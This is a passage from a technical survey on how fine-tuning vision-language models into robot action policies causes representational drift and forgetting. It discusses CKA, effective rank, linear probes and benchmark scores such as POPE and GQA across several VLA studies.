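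| Layers compared | OpenVLA and OFT | OFT models tuned on different suites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 | |
| 1–15 | above 0.999 | |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.998–0.999 |
| 28 | 0.980 | |
| 31 (last) | 0.917–0.938 | 0.973–0.992 |

Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reshapes the last third of the backbone and leaves the early and middle layers intact. Most of the change comes at the last layer, where a cosine of 0.917 corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees, compared with 11 degrees at layer 28 and less than 3 degrees in layers 1 to 15. Layer 0 differs by 9 to 14 degrees, which they attribute to a difference in the input embeddings. The right-hand column provides a baseline by comparing four OFT models, each tuned on a different suite, which differ from one another by 7 to 13 degrees at the last layer. A change of fine-tuning data could therefore account for part of the gap between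 OpenVLA and OFT.

The early layers may have changed more than these numbers show. Averaging over images first leaves one vector per model, so a layer could lose every difference between a mug and a bowl and still have the same average. CKA would detect that kind of rearrangement, though it discards the uniform shift that this measure captures. Grant and colleagues also compare two robot policies with each other, not with the original VLM, so the result describes how a new action format changes a policy that had already drifted. The two policies also differ in their attention pattern. According to Shi and colleagues, OFT uses attention in both directions and OpenVLA doesn't. The experiment did not systematically vary data volume or training length, and it did not vary the web-data share at all.

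Still, fine-tuning often changes the later layers of language models most. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) used CKA on models fine-tuned for text tasks and found that the early layers resembled the pretrained model, while the later layers formed a separate group suited to the new task. This makes sense because the later layers are closest to the loss and have to produce the new kind of output.

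The pattern has exceptions. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares two driving VLAs with the VLMs they came from, on questions about traffic scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 comes from Cosmos-Reason-2, and OpenREAD from Qwen3-VL-8B. In OpenREAD, the CKA distance grows smoothly with depth. In Alpamayo, it is largest in the middle, at around 0.9 in layers 5 to 23, and on two of the four kinds of question it averages only about 0.12 in the last ten layers. Averaging over those two groups of layers would give about 0.63, which is far from the typical distance in either group.

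### A real case of lost directions

Alpamayo's last ten layers look well preserved by CKA, but they are not. Chembu and colleagues also computed the effective rank of each layer, a measure of how many directions its features really use. With $p_i$ as the share of variance along direction $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is $k$ when the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions. In the last ten layers of Cosmos-Reason-2, it averages between 43 and 58 on three of the four kinds of question, compared with between 1.4 and 3.7 in Alpamayo. Nearly all the differences between inputs in Alpamayo now lie along a few directions. These directions were already among the strongest in the parent model, which is why CKA remains high.

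This effect can be extreme. Suppose the parent's strongest direction holds 19% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over 60 others, giving an effective rank of 45. If training erases everything except the strongest direction, 81% of the variance is lost, but CKA is still 0.88, a distance of 0.12. Real layers are less tidy, but the example shows that a distance as small as Alpamayo's can occur even when most of the variance is lost.

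The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. The benchmark has four groups of questions: which elements of a scene cause the car's behavior, what is associated with that behavior, what would change under an intervention, and what would have happened if the past had been different.

| Question type | Alpamayo: CKA distance, last ten layers | Alpamayo: accuracy below its parent | OpenREAD: CKA distance, last ten layers |
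|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 0.124 | 42.7 points | 0.014 |
| Associations | | 47.0 points | 0.014 |
| Interventions | 0.113 | 34.6 points | 0.036 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.411 | 18.3 points | 0.265 |

Alpamayo's accuracy falls least on counterfactual questions, where its last layers are furthest from the parent's as measured by CKA. Its effective rank on those questions recovers to about the parent's level. Using last-layer CKA distance to measure damage would therefore rank the question types almost backward. Effective rank is worth plotting next to every CKA curve because it requires only the singular values of the centered feature matrix.

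OpenREAD shows no collapse. Its effective rank is higher than its parent's on all four kinds of question, and it scores only 2.3 points below Qwen3-VL-8B overall, while Alpamayo scores 33.7 points below its parent. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from Alpamayo's training recipe rather than from driving data in general. OpenREAD does show that training on driving data doesn't always cause collapse, but the pairs also differ in their starting VLM and training data. Like VLA-Trace, the study compares finished models, so it can't separate the effects of data volume, training length and web data.

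### Choices that change the answer

The measured distance depends heavily on the inputs. In the OpenREAD column, every row uses the same weights, but the distance is 19 times as large on counterfactual questions as on questions about causes. A drift study should therefore measure drift on web images and on robot scenes separately. Drift on robot scenes includes the adaptation that a policy needs, whereas drift on street photographs and captions is mostly a side effect.

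Robot scenes are also few and similar. LIBERO's four suites contain 40 tasks, so even thousands of frames come with only about 40 different instructions. A CKA score for text features on these frames therefore covers very little language. If frames from several scenes go into one matrix, differences between scenes may dominate the score. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* instead computes CKA within each scene and averages the results, which gives more weight to differences within a scene, such as the position of the arm or an object.

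**Prompt format.** Robot training leads a policy to associate its usual prompt with actions. OpenVLA's prompt, for example, asks what action the robot should take. Given that prompt, the checkpoint may be about to output an action and the original VLM a sentence, which would explain part of the difference in their features. Shi and colleagues use neutral sentences to avoid this. Measuring with both formats would show how much of the drift appears only with the action prompt. In either format, the VLM and the checkpoint must receive exactly the same text.

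Pooling features by averaging over positions removes information about where things are. If the features for "mug on the left" and "mug on the right" differ only in which patches hold the mug, their averages are nearly identical. To avoid this, the experimenter can treat the patches within a frame as the samples and compute CKA frame by frame. When image and text are pooled together, with 256 patches and 12 words, the image contributes 96% of the average, so the joint features are mostly vision features. Special tokens can also distort a short text average, which is one reason to leave out the marker that opens the sequence.

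The comparison also depends on where the experimenter reads the features. A transformer layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Features read from the stream include everything earlier layers added, so they tend to look more alike than features read from the layer's own output. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) warns that high CKA between layers may partly reflect these residual connections, and that two layers can have high CKA while encoding different features. Reading from the stream is reasonable because later layers use it, but a change in one layer's own output will look smaller there.

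**Sample size.** Too few inputs make drift look smaller than it is. If two models' features are entirely unrelated and each set spreads its variance evenly over $D$ directions, linear CKA on $N$ random inputs is not 0 but roughly

$$\frac{D}{D+N}.$$

With 4,096 directions and 500 inputs, the CKA between unrelated features is 0.89. Real features use far fewer directions, and with 50 directions and the same 500 inputs, it is 0.09. A debiased form of CKA, which leaves out each input's similarity to itself, removes most of this inflation.

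To check how much of a CKA score comes from sample size, one can shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input is paired with a different one, and recompute the score. Grant and colleagues did this when they compared two layers within π0.5's action expert. CKA was 0.79 with the correct pairing and 0.02 after shuffling, so sample size explains very little of the similarity. Shi and colleagues list the lack of such a baseline as a limitation of VLA-Trace.

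Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so 5,000 frames from 40 episodes contain much less information than 5,000 separate photographs. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole tasks or episodes.

**Repeated seeds.** The repeated seeds in the grid show how much drift varies between runs of the same recipe. Resampling inputs shows only how precisely drift has been measured for one checkpoint. If three seeds at 3,000 hours give drifts of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.23 at some layer, a drift of 0.22 at 20,000 hours is no evidence that more data increases drift, even if resampling inputs gives a very narrow interval.

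Comparing the seeds with one another shows whether they moved away from the VLM in similar ways, which their distances from it cannot show. In the 2021 study of language models, later layers moved away from the pretrained model but remained similar across random restarts on the same task. If robot policies behave the same way, most of their drift is a consistent response to the training data. If the seeds end up as far from one another as from the VLM, much of the drift is random, and a change in data volume would need to have a large effect to be distinguishable from the variation between seeds.

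## Testing what probes can still read from the backbone

A high CKA score doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint's features still distinguish red from blue, so a drift study also needs probes. Probe decay is the drop in a probe's accuracy as robot training goes on. What it measures depends on whether the probe was trained on the original VLM's features or the checkpoint's own, and neither choice is standard. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that research on networks that learn one task after another uses several measures of forgetting in features.

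### Fixed and retrained probes

A fixed probe is trained once, on the original VLM's features. Its accuracy can fall just because the features have moved, even if they contain as much information as before. A retrained probe is fitted from scratch at every checkpoint, so it can still read information that has moved. Its accuracy falls only when that kind of probe can no longer read the information from the features.

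*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines forgetting with retrained probes. Let $f_0$ be the VLM's features and $f_t$ the features at step $t$, with $W_0$ and $W_t$ the best linear probes for each. If $A(W,f)$ is a probe's accuracy on test inputs, the loss of readable information is

$$L_{\text{retrained}} = A(W_0,f_0)-A(W_t,f_t).$$

Applying the old probe to the new features gives a different quantity:

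$$L_{\text{fixed}} = A(W_0,f_0)-A(W_0,f_t).$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the accuracy that the old probe loses only because the features moved.

The earlier example of red and blue mugs and bowls shows how the two probes differ. The shape feature is ±10, the color feature is ±1, and the probe reads color from the sign of the color feature.

| Change during training | Fixed color probe | Retrained color probe |
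|---|---|---|
| The two features trade places | 50% | 100% |
| The color feature shifts by +2 for every object | 50% | 100% |
| The color feature goes to zero | 50% | 50% |
| The shape feature shrinks from ±10 to ±1 | 100% | 100% |

CKA stays at 1 in the first two cases, so a fixed probe can catch changes that CKA misses. In the last case, CKA drops to 0.71, but the fixed probe detects no change because it doesn't use shape. A fixed probe therefore detects changes only along the directions it reads.

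A fixed probe is a good proxy for any component that stays frozen during robot training, such as an output layer, because both would misread features that have shifted. When the whole backbone trains, later layers can adapt to the shift, so a retrained probe better indicates what information those layers could still use.

An intermediate option is to translate the drifted features with a linear map before probing them. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) did this with image classifiers and restored a substantial part of the information about visual concepts. For a VLA, an experimenter could fit such a map on ordinary photographs and then apply the VLM's old probe to the translated features of other photographs. If accuracy recovers, the information was still present, and a linear map was enough to make it readable again.

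The feature directions that a probe reads can change quickly during training. *FiberTune* (2026) trained a linear probe for robot actions alongside the policy OpenVLA-OFT and saved the probe every 5,000 steps from step 5,000 to step 20,000. Each saved probe read seven directions in the features. Between consecutive saves, the average cosine between the two sets of directions was 0.80 to 0.88, or a turn of about 28 to 37 degrees. Some of that turn may come from the probe's own learning rather than from changes in the features. Still, a probe saved at step 5,000 could be badly out of date by step 20,000.

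### A procedure with controls

The same labeled images can produce both curves.

1. Choose some properties that robot data rarely shows, such as traffic signs, and some that robots use, such as color.
2. Divide the labeled images into training and test sets by object, task or recording, never by frame.
3. Train a probe on the VLM's features. Save it together with the mean and scale that standardize those features.
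4. At every checkpoint, apply the saved probe with the saved mean and scale. This gives the fixed curve.
5. At the same checkpoint, compute a new mean and scale and train a new probe of the same size on the same images. This gives the retrained curve.
6. Repeat the procedure with control labels.

Saving the mean matters because recomputing it would cancel a uniform shift, so the fixed probe would miss the second change in the table above.

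*PAIR* (2026) probes a VLA on 500 frames from ten LIBERO tasks. It keeps all frames of a trajectory in the same set, which avoids putting nearly identical images in both the training and test sets, and it computes its preprocessing from the training set alone.

Control labels are random classes that show how much a probe can memorize. Suppose an experimenter wants to test whether features encode fragility. The experimenter assigns each object to class A or B by coin flip and uses that class for every photograph of the object. If a probe predicts these classes for new photographs of the same objects, it must have memorized each object's class. It could predict fragility the same way, even if the features don't encode it. The useful measure is therefore accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels.

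Holding out whole objects makes this kind of memorization useless, because a probe can't predict a random label better than chance for an object it has never seen. Holding out whole tasks does the same for instructions. Control accuracy should then be at chance, and a higher score suggests a leak between training and test data.

A retrained probe can score well above zero on a concept the model never learned, because the probe learns from its own examples. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) studies methods for making image classifiers forget a class, and its baseline is a model retrained without that class. A linear probe on the baseline's features still recognized the class 45.1% of the time. A probe for traffic signs that falls to 45% may therefore have reached its floor. Running the same probe on a network that never trained on traffic signs would measure that floor.

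It also helps to probe for something that robot training should add, because a backbone that has lost none of its original information could otherwise look ideal even if it has learned nothing about control. Dalal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the robot's action from the backbone's features. A frozen backbone gained no action information, and a co-trained VLA behaved similarly. Their own method, which keeps text features close to the original while aligning language with actions, reached an $R^2$ of 0.60 at layer 22, meaning the probe explained 60% of the variation in actions.

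### ImageNet accuracy after naive and aligned fine-tuning

*Don't Blind Your VLA* uses retrained probes to compare three versions of OpenVLA. The authors averaged each model's visual features over image positions and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

| Model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA before fine-tuning | 79.88% |
| OpenVLA after naive fine-tuning | 77.48% |
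| OpenVLA after fine-tuning with alignment | 82.13% |
| C-RADIOv3, the vision model that guides the alignment | 87.31% |

Both fine-tuned models trained on 1,400 simulated demonstrations for 60,000 steps at a batch size of 8, using small low-rank additions to the weights. The aligned version had an extra loss that pulled its image features toward those of C-RADIOv3, a strong vision model. The two runs therefore differ in training objective but not in robot data or training length, and neither used web data.

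Naive fine-tuning lowered the score by 2.4 points. If the test set has the usual 50 images per class, each score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the drop is probably real for these checkpoints. But all runs used the same seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The "pretrained" model in this comparison is OpenVLA after robot pretraining, so the 2.4 points measure only the damage from task fine-tuning. A probe on Prismatic, OpenVLA's original VLM, would show how much damage robot pretraining had already done.

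The aligned model scores 2.25 points above the starting checkpoint, so alignment did more than prevent a loss. It probably transferred some of C-RADIOv3's ability to distinguish photographs, so the higher score isn't evidence that the VLM's original knowledge survived.

### Color survives while signs and symbols decline

The same paper introduces VL-Think, a set of eight tests in which a simulated robot must put a carrot on the board that shows a named color, sign or symbol. Moving the carrot is easy, so most failures should come from choosing the wrong board. A VLM takes the tests by answering, from the opening image, whether the named board is there and whether it is on the left, in the center or on the right.

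| Category | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Odd or even number | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Laundry symbols | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Traffic signs | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Arrows | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Weather symbols | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Public information signs | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The table quantifies the pattern described earlier, in which performance holds up on color but declines on categories thought to be missing from robot data. If each scene has three boards, as the answer options suggest, random choice succeeds about a third of the time. OpenVLA scores at or below that level on traffic signs, arrows, weather, laundry and public information. Prismatic was barely above it on laundry symbols, so the small drop there is weak evidence about forgetting.

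VL-Think tests behavior rather than features, and Prismatic answers in words while OpenVLA has to move the carrot. OpenVLA's color score shows that it can reach the right board when it understands the instruction. But color words are common in robot instructions, so OpenVLA has had practice connecting them to movements. It may still recognize a yield sign but never have learned to act on one. Retraining a probe for traffic signs on both models would show whether OpenVLA still recognizes them.

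Alignment raised the scores for color and shape but left those for traffic signs and arrows almost unchanged, despite the gain on ImageNet-100. A probe on everyday photographs therefore can't replace probes on the skills being studied.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* also plots features of the words "cup," "bottle" and "knife" in two dimensions. The three groups are separate in Prismatic but overlap heavily in OpenVLA, even though robots handle these objects. The authors call the plots illustrative only, because the projection distorts distances. A linear probe can perfectly separate groups in the full feature space even if they overlap in two dimensions.

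### Instruction retrieval over 30,000 steps

*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* comes closest to plotting drift over training steps. It takes seven checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart, as π0 trains on LIBERO tasks, and tests whether the policy's features still identify the instruction at each one.

The probe compared π0's layer-10 features, averaged over the positions that produce actions, with instruction vectors from a separate, frozen text encoder. Two small networks, called projection heads, learned to place matching features and instructions close together. The score is how often the nearest match is correct, searching from features to instructions and from instructions to features. The heads were trained on eight tasks from each of LIBERO's four suites and tested on the remaining two in each.

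Retrieval starts at 62.74%, falls sharply early in fine-tuning, recovers partly, and declines again late in training. Success on familiar tasks rises through almost all of training, while success under changed conditions roughly follows the retrieval curve.

The heads were retrained at every checkpoint, so a simple rotation of the features can't explain the decline. The curve's shape resembles the one Palit and colleagues found in a language model, but the cause is probably different. A uniform shift caused the early collapse in their results, and a retrained head can subtract that kind of shift.

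Training length changed along this curve, while the dataset stayed fixed at 50 demonstrations per task and the run used no web data. By step 30,000, π0 had processed 960,000 samples at a batch size of 32. The result is evidence that longer training on the same narrow data can reduce the information probes can read from the backbone, though not steadily.

The curve begins with π0 after robot pretraining, so it measures only the second stage. It couldn't start from PaliGemma, π0's original VLM, which has no positions that produce actions. The features also appear to come from the action expert, because both are 1,024 numbers wide, while PaliGemma's language model is 2,048 wide. The decline could therefore reflect a change in what the expert takes from the backbone or a loss in the backbone itself. Repeating the test at the image and instruction positions would distinguish these cases and let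 the curve begin at the VLM.

The score is also hard to judge in absolute terms. Guessing would give 12.5% if each search covers all eight held-out instructions, but 50% if it covers only the two from the same suite, which would make the starting score of 62.74% weak. With so few instructions, the curve can change shape noticeably if just one becomes easier or harder to match.

A different probe suggests that the instruction survives fine-tuning where it enters the model. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the requested object but kept the scene the same, using ten LIBERO scenes with six possible targets each. Retrained linear probes on the instruction's words identified the target almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, another VLA, both before and after fine-tuning. But the robots mostly reached for the object that normally goes with the scene.

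However, this probe's task was easy because all 60 combinations used one sentence pattern with ten object names, so the probe only had to identify which name was in the sentence. The retrieval test in *Semantic Anchoring* requires matching new tasks using features at the action positions. The two results are compatible if the object's name can still be read at the instruction positions while less of its meaning reaches the action positions.

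Jiang and colleagues also found that the readable information had become less prominent after fine-tuning, which probe accuracy alone would not have shown. They split the instruction features into 12 components shared by the models before and after fine-tuning, then measured how much of each component's variation depended on the target and how much on the scene. From layer 2 onward, all 12 depended more on the scene and less on the target after fine-tuning.

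### Physical and non-physical properties of objects

Xu also measured prominence with representational similarity analysis (RSA). For every pair of objects, RSA measures the distance between their features and their difference in some property, such as mass. The score is the rank correlation between these distances and differences across all pairs. It is 1 if pairs that differ more in mass always have features that are further apart, and about 0 if mass is unrelated to the distances between features.

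RSA involves no training, so there is no choice between fixed and retrained probes. It measures how much a property organizes the features, while probes test whether the property can be read from them. Probes could read fragility above chance from the image features of robot-pretrained VLAs, so it was available to the model. But its RSA score was no higher than zero, which means it did little to organize those features.

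Five of Xu's twelve properties are physical: mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size. The other seven include material, category, price and the room where an object belongs. The table lists average changes in RSA scores.

| Training stage and features | Physical | Non-physical |
|---|---|---|
| Robot pretraining, object's name | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| LIBERO fine-tuning, object's name | −0.01 | −0.07 |
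| LIBERO fine-tuning, main camera | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| LIBERO fine-tuning, wrist camera | −0.03 | +0.03 |

Robot pretraining lowered the probe scores of all twelve properties at the object's name, but changed no score by more than 0.024 in image features. The ranking of the properties stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.91 at the name and 0.97 in the image features. Robot pretraining weakened the inherited organization without replacing it with one based on how objects behave when a robot lifts them.

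Probes on the same models suggest the opposite order, with physical properties lost first. At the object's name, fragility, mass (0.08) and deformability (0.07) had three of the four largest drops in probe accuracy. In RSA, physical properties lost less than half as much as the others, probably in part because their scores were lower to begin with. Even after robot pretraining, location scored 0.29 at the object's name, while no physical property scored above 0.21. The evidence therefore doesn't show that either group decays first.

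For mass, the probe results also depended on where the features came from. Accuracy fell for features taken from the object's name but rose by 0.08 for features taken from the images. Robot training may have moved the model's information about mass from words to pictures, although Xu's tests of lifting motions found no sign that the policies adapt to an object's mass.

The evidence on fine-tuning is weaker than the evidence on robot pretraining. It comes from five VLAs and only 13 LIBERO objects, which make 78 pairs, and Xu considered probes too noisy to use on a set this small. The largest loss, 0.14 for material, could be quite different with other objects. Averaging over models doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the results for every model come from the same 13 objects.

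Xu's labels also limit comparison with VL-Think. GPT-4.1 assigned most of them from the objects' names, so "color" means an object's typical color, whereas VL-Think uses the color shown on the board.

### Depth in the last layers

A robot seems to need depth information, but robot training can make that information harder to read. Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, compared the VLM Molmo2-ER with MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a VLA that started from the same weights. They trained a new probe at each of the 36 layers to estimate the distance to every pixel in LIBERO images. The score is the share of pixels where the probe's estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of a specialized depth model's estimate.

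The VLA scored lower than the VLM at every layer, and even its best layer, at 0.652, was below the VLM's worst, at 0.663. The gap was largest at the last layer, where the VLM scored 0.752 and the VLA 0.506. Over the last eight layers, the VLM's score rose by 0.040 while the VLA's fell by 0.123.

Part of this late drop came from interference. When Hackett and colleagues deleted the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in the last three layers, a new probe on the VLA's final layer scored 0.584 instead of 0.506. The same deletion raised the VLM's score by only 0.015. Earlier layers of the VLA still held depth information, but the last layers made it harder to read. A failed probe at one layer therefore does not prove that the whole backbone has lost the information.

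The probe had 41.8 million parameters and trained on a few hundred images from similar scenes. It could have learned the typical layout of a LIBERO table, so a score of 0.506 doesn't necessarily mean that half the depth information survived. Training it on features from shuffled images would show what score it can reach from the layout alone.

The pair also spans several training stages. MolmoAct2's backbone first trained on robot and web-style data together, then stayed frozen while an action expert trained, and finally trained on LIBERO robot data alone. Probing the checkpoint just before the last stage would show whether the loss began while training still included web-style data or only after that data was removed.

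### What decays first

No study has yet shown the order in which different kinds of information decline during training. Only *Semantic Anchoring* measures more than two points along a single run, and it tracks one kind of information. The other studies compare finished models, which shows how much each kind of information declined but not when.

The best-supported difference is between words and images. Across Xu's seven VLAs, robot pretraining weakened information about objects mainly at the words naming them, in both probes and RSA, and left image features nearly unchanged on average. Three of the VLAs started from the same VLM, PaliGemma, so the seven are not independent tests. The result also covers only household objects in robot scenes and may not hold for street signs in photographs.

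VL-Think shows larger losses, for signs and symbols, but in one pair of models and without probes. The depth result is detailed but also comes from one pair. Together, these results cast doubt on a simple rule that robot policies retain the information they need, because color survives while depth becomes harder to read, even in the robot's own scenes.

The grid of runs described earlier could show the order in which the backbone loses information about different visual properties. An experimenter could run probes for traffic signs, color, object category and depth at the same checkpoints as the CKA curve, and record the training step at which each probe's performance has fallen by half of its total decline. Comparing those steps between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of robot data would show whether more data changes the order, the speed or only the final loss.

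## Plotting the loss of vision-language skills during robot training

CKA and probes examine a backbone's features, but many claims about forgetting rest on a simpler test, in which researchers ask the backbone questions about pictures after robot training and count the correct answers. Repeating the test at many checkpoints gives a forgetting curve, which plots a pretrained skill, or the loss on pretraining-like data, against training steps or data volume. Low scores are easy to misread because a model can fail a question either by not knowing the answer or by producing a reply that isn't an answer at all.

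### Building the curve

The backbone of a VLA is still a VLM, so an experimenter can detach it and test it like any other VLM. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this at the Toyota Research Institute in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, using VLMEvalKit, an open toolkit for running VLM benchmarks. They tested finished policies, whereas plotting the loss over training requires running the same tests at every saved checkpoint.

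1. Save the vision encoder, the language model and the output layer that turns features into words. Load them into the original VLM's code without the action expert. If training used low-rank additions, merge them into the weights first.
2. Run the procedure on the step-0 checkpoint. It should score exactly what the original VLM scores, and any gap means that the detaching went wrong.
3. Ask every checkpoint the same questions with the same prompt and image size, always taking the most probable next token. Keep the raw replies.
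4. Mark each reply as valid or invalid, and each valid reply as correct or incorrect.
5. Compute the loss on a fixed set of captioned photographs that appear in no run's training data.

If $v$ is the share of valid replies and $c$ is the accuracy among them, the usual benchmark score is $v \cdot c$. A score of 40% on a four-choice test could come from a model that answers every question and gets 40% right, or from one that gives valid replies to only half the questions and gets 80% of those right. The first model has lost much of the skill, while the second scores low mostly because it often fails to give a valid reply. The questions that still get valid replies may be the easy ones, so $c$ should be compared with the original VLM's accuracy on those same questions.

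The caption loss avoids the problem of invalid replies, because the model never has to write anything. For a caption with words $w_1,\dots,w_T$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid \text{image}, w_{1:t-1}).$$

This number changes smoothly and can rise well before any answer flips from right to wrong. It still mixes several kinds of damage, but two simple calculations help to separate them. The first applies to policies that output action tokens. Let $P_{\text{text}}$ be the total probability that the model gives to ordinary text tokens at some position. Then

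$$-\log p(w) = -\log P_{\text{text}} - \log\frac{p(w)}{P_{\text{text}}}.$$

If robot training moves 99% of the probability to action tokens but leaves the proportions among words unchanged, the first term adds 4.6 to the loss on every word and the second term doesn't change. In that case, the model still ranks the words as well as it did before.

The other calculation repeats the measurement with each caption paired with the wrong photograph. Suppose the original VLM has a loss of 1.5 with the right pictures and 2.5 with the wrong ones, so the right picture lowers the loss by 1.0. If a checkpoint has losses of 4.0 and 5.0, it has become much worse at captions in general, but the right picture still lowers its loss by the same amount. If both losses are 4.0, the checkpoint no longer uses the picture.

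Runs that include web data need a second set of evaluation captions from a source outside the web pool. Low loss on captions that resemble the training samples shows only that the model has kept the skills it is still being trained on.

### Why the first few thousand steps need many checkpoints

*StarVLA* (2026), a report on an open codebase for training VLAs, says that a VLM trained on actions alone loses pretrained skills "within thousands of steps". Its evidence comes from ST4VLA, a study by Ye and colleagues that used the codebase. They tracked scores on RefCOCO-g, which tests whether the model can draw a box around the object a phrase describes, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. With robot data alone, the score fell to near-random levels within 20,000 steps. Since a reply with no readable box also counts as a miss, the drop may reflect a loss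 of the answer format as well as a loss of the ability to locate objects.

The codebase's standard recipes save a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, which would put only two points on that fall. Sparse checkpoints can also hide how quickly a skill was lost. For example, a skill might fall from 80% to 20%, with most of the drop in the first 5,000 steps of one run but spread over the first 50,000 steps of another. The two runs would look the same at step 100,000, even though the first was almost as bad after a twentieth of the training.

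A collapse in vision-language skills in the first few thousand training steps can't be an effect of data volume, though it may well depend on what the data contains. In the invented run used earlier, with a batch size of 256 and 10% web data, the model sees about 230 robot samples per step, or 64 hours of robot data after 1,000 steps. That is 2% of a 3,000-hour dataset and 0.3% of a 20,000-hour one. If the smaller dataset is a random part of the larger, the two runs have trained on nearly equivalent data by then. The smaller dataset lasts until about step 47,000, and only after that does its run repeat samples while the other still gets new ones.

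A sensible schedule would save checkpoints at steps 0, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000, then every 10,000 steps. Lin and colleagues raise the learning rate from zero over the first 1,000 steps, as many recipes do, so the first three checkpoints show how much damage occurs before the rate peaks. The later checkpoints show whether scores have settled. In Ye and colleagues' study, the grounding score oscillated under ordinary co-training, so a single final checkpoint could have landed on a high or a low. Averaging the scores of a few neighboring checkpoints gives a fairer end point.

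### What a POPE score of 0.04% can mean

The most dramatic result is the one mentioned earlier from *TwinBrainVLA*, where robot-only training cut Qwen3-VL's POPE score from 88.87% to 0.04% and an even mixture with image-text data didn't prevent the damage. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture, and the right answer to half the questions is "yes". A model that couldn't see the pictures would score about 50% by guessing, so blindness alone cannot explain a score near zero. To give valid answers and get almost all of them wrong, a model would have to recognize the objects and then say the opposite.

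*TwinBrainVLA* does not state how the test counts replies, so we cannot be sure that the model stopped saying yes or no, although that is the natural conclusion. At least three scoring methods are plausible. A strict rule counts anything other than a clear yes or no as wrong. A lenient rule looks for a "no" and treats every other reply as a "yes". The third is an F1 score, often used to report POPE results, which combines the share of "yes" replies that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds.

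| Model's replies | Accuracy, strict rule | Accuracy, lenient rule | F1, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random yes or no | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Always "no" | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Meaningless text without a "no" | 0% | 50% | 0% |

A score of 0.04% is hard to reconcile with the lenient rule, under which meaningless text would score 50%. Under the strict rule, it means about four correct answers to POPE's usual 9,000 questions, and nearly every reply must have been invalid. If the figure is an F1 score, it corresponds to about one correct "yes", and the model may have given a valid "no" to every other question. The raw replies would show which explanation is right. In each case, the score doesn't show whether the backbone can still recognize objects in a photograph.

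Co-training may still protect POPE accuracy, even though the even mixture failed to. *StarVLA* lists a POPE accuracy of 78.0% for Ye and colleagues' ordinary co-training run and 86.2% when they added spatial pretraining and prompts. It lists no score for the robot-only model, so how much co-training helped is unknown. Two "1:1" runs can also differ within the StarVLA codebase, which *TwinBrainVLA* uses to train its policies. Each step processes one batch of robot data and one of image-text data, then multiplies the text loss by a factor that the user sets. If that factor is small, the image-text data has little influence even though the batches are equal.

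The POPE score of zero fits ChatVLA's account of "spurious forgetting", in which a little retraining can bring the skill back. But a model that had lost both the answer format and the knowledge would also score zero. Testing the account directly would require retraining the damaged checkpoint, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model.

### The Toyota Research Institute's comparison

Lin and colleagues describe in much more detail what happens to a backbone's answers. In total, their study covers 89 policies, about 4,000 hours of robot and human manipulation data, and 50 million image-text samples. The robot-only policy trained on 523 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot, for 200,000 steps at a batch size of 128.

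All the policies started from PaliGemma2-PT, a pretrained VLM without instruction tuning. Lin and colleagues also tested PaliGemma2-Mix, a version further trained to follow instructions. The table shows three of the benchmarks they used. GQA has short-answer questions about photographs, and SEED is multiple choice. MME-P has paired yes-or-no questions about each picture, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and a maximum score of 2,000.

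| Backbone | GQA | SEED | MME-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-PT, before robot training | 31.68 | 0.24 | 702 |
| PaliGemma2-Mix | 59.81 | 0.70 | 1,449 |
| Robot data only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 194 |
| With standard image-text data | 57.69 | 0.49 | 88 |
| With descriptions of human videos | 0.02 | 0.09 | 105 |
| With all the helpful data types | 58.02 | 0.63 | 1,320 |
| Random guessing | | 0.25 | 750 |

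Lin and colleagues describe the robot-only model as "losing all ability to generate language". It scores far below chance on SEED, and on MME-P it scores below even the 500 points that a model would get by always answering "yes". A learned habit of writing action tokens can't be the cause, because this policy has none. Its action module reads the hidden state of a single added token from the last four layers, and the loss on actions never passes through the model's word predictions. Training changed the features, and nothing in the loss kept them readable for the output layer, which is in the same position as the fixed probe described earlier. It is unknown how much information a newly trained probe could still recover from them.

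The backbone co-trained on robot and image-text data scores 26 points higher on GQA than PaliGemma2-PT, the model it started from, but much of that gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from understanding pictures better. PaliGemma2-PT had never learned to answer questions in the form these benchmarks expect, and it performs at chance on SEED and slightly below chance on MME-P. Instruction tuning without any robot data raises the same family of models by 28 points on GQA.

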